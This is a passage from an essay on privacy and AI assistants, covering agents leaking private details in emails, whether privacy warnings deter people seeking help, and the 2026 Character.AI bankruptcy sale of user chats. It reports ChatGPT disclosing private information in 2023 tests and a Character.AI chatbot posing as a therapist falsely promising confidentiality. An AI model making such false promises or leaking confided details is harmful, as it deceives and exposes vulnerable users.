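An agent can misjudge who should know something and share it before the user sees the mistake. In 2023, Niloofar Mireshghallah and co-workers tested ChatGPT on scenarios based on contextual integrity. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, it disclosed private information where humans would not. Models from 2023 are long out of date, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens with today's agents.

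A useful test of a current agent would give it an inbox like Nora's and ask it to tell the school that her sister will collect the children on Friday. The testers would check whether the email mentions the divorce, the therapist or the lawyer's advice. They would also check whether it gives the sister's name and the day, since an agent could avoid revealing anything private by telling the school nothing. They should judge the agent by the emails it writes, because an agent that says it would never share a diagnosis might still put one in a message.

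Even a low rate of mistakes adds up. If an agent includes something it shouldn't in 2% of its emails, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 emails is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The rate also doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. Telling the school that Nora is busy on Friday is a small indiscretion, while telling her husband's lawyer about the affair could affect the whole case. As a precaution, before writing to somebody for the first time, the agent could show her any sensitive facts in the message.

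### Warnings and people who need help

Warnings about privacy could drive away the people who most need an assistant. Someone who has finally decided to describe a threat her husband made might end the chat if the first reply is about data retention. In the experiment by Loewenstein and his colleagues, even strong promises of confidentiality made students reveal less, so a frank warning might easily do the same. The study by Nezhad and colleagues can't show whether warnings would deter people in need, because its students were handling invented details and had no personal need for help.

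A rough calculation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose a general warning makes one person in 20 give up on getting help, and halves the risk of a harmful leak for each of the other 19, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The warning then prevents about 0.01 leaks for every person it drives away, so it is worth giving only if a leak is at least about 100 times as bad as going without help. It could be worthwhile for someone who wants a joke about their boss, because going without one does them almost no harm, but it probably isn't for someone who is being threatened.

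The objection is strongest against warnings that make people wonder whether to speak at all. An assistant can instead say "You don't need to tell me his name," which reduces the risk while inviting the person to continue. In an emergency, the assistant should help first and explain data storage later. The provider can explain its general policy when someone opens an account and is more likely to be calm enough to read it.

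None of this justifies hiding the facts. If Nora asks whether anyone else can read the conversation, the assistant should tell her the truth even if she then leaves, because otherwise it would be getting her secrets by deceiving her. If Nora and her husband share a tablet, the most urgent help the assistant can give may be a warning to check whether he can open her account.

### The sale of Character.AI

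An assistant can promise little about its users' secrets, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a large chatbot company, showed. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and was seeking to sell or license substantially all of its assets. Those assets included its users' conversations.

Character.AI's privacy policy had said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). One of its chatbots, posing as a therapist, went further and told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). That was untrue even before the bankruptcy, because the company also had the conversations. Its documentation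 says that it trains its models on them.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's asset sale, which included users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*). The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters presented as therapists and doctors. The sale would also include IP addresses and, for some users, risk scores that the company had assigned. The states objected that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI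 Users’ Private Chats*).

At that point, the leading offer was a $10 million contract with a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy and user consent lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitment about privacy after that. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", which would include the people who wrote them.

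Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company says that user information will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. It denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, arguing that the new owner will keep the service running, and says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

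Some of the companion users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed were more afraid of losing their conversations than of a company keeping them, and they might be glad to have their chats moved. That is a reason to let each adult choose, but the $10 million contract was written to avoid giving them a choice. Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main concerns but doesn't help the adults who confided in a chatbot playing a therapist. Jones also points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what the models learned from them, and the models are part of the sale.

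Unlike a friend, an assistant can't guarantee that a secret will be kept, because it doesn't control its provider's records. The provider may not control them either after a bankruptcy. If Nora asks her assistant to keep the affair secret, it can offer to leave the affair out of anything it drafts for her. It can also tell her what the provider's policy says today, and that the policy or the owner could change. It should tell her that she can get help with the holiday schedule without mentioning the affair.
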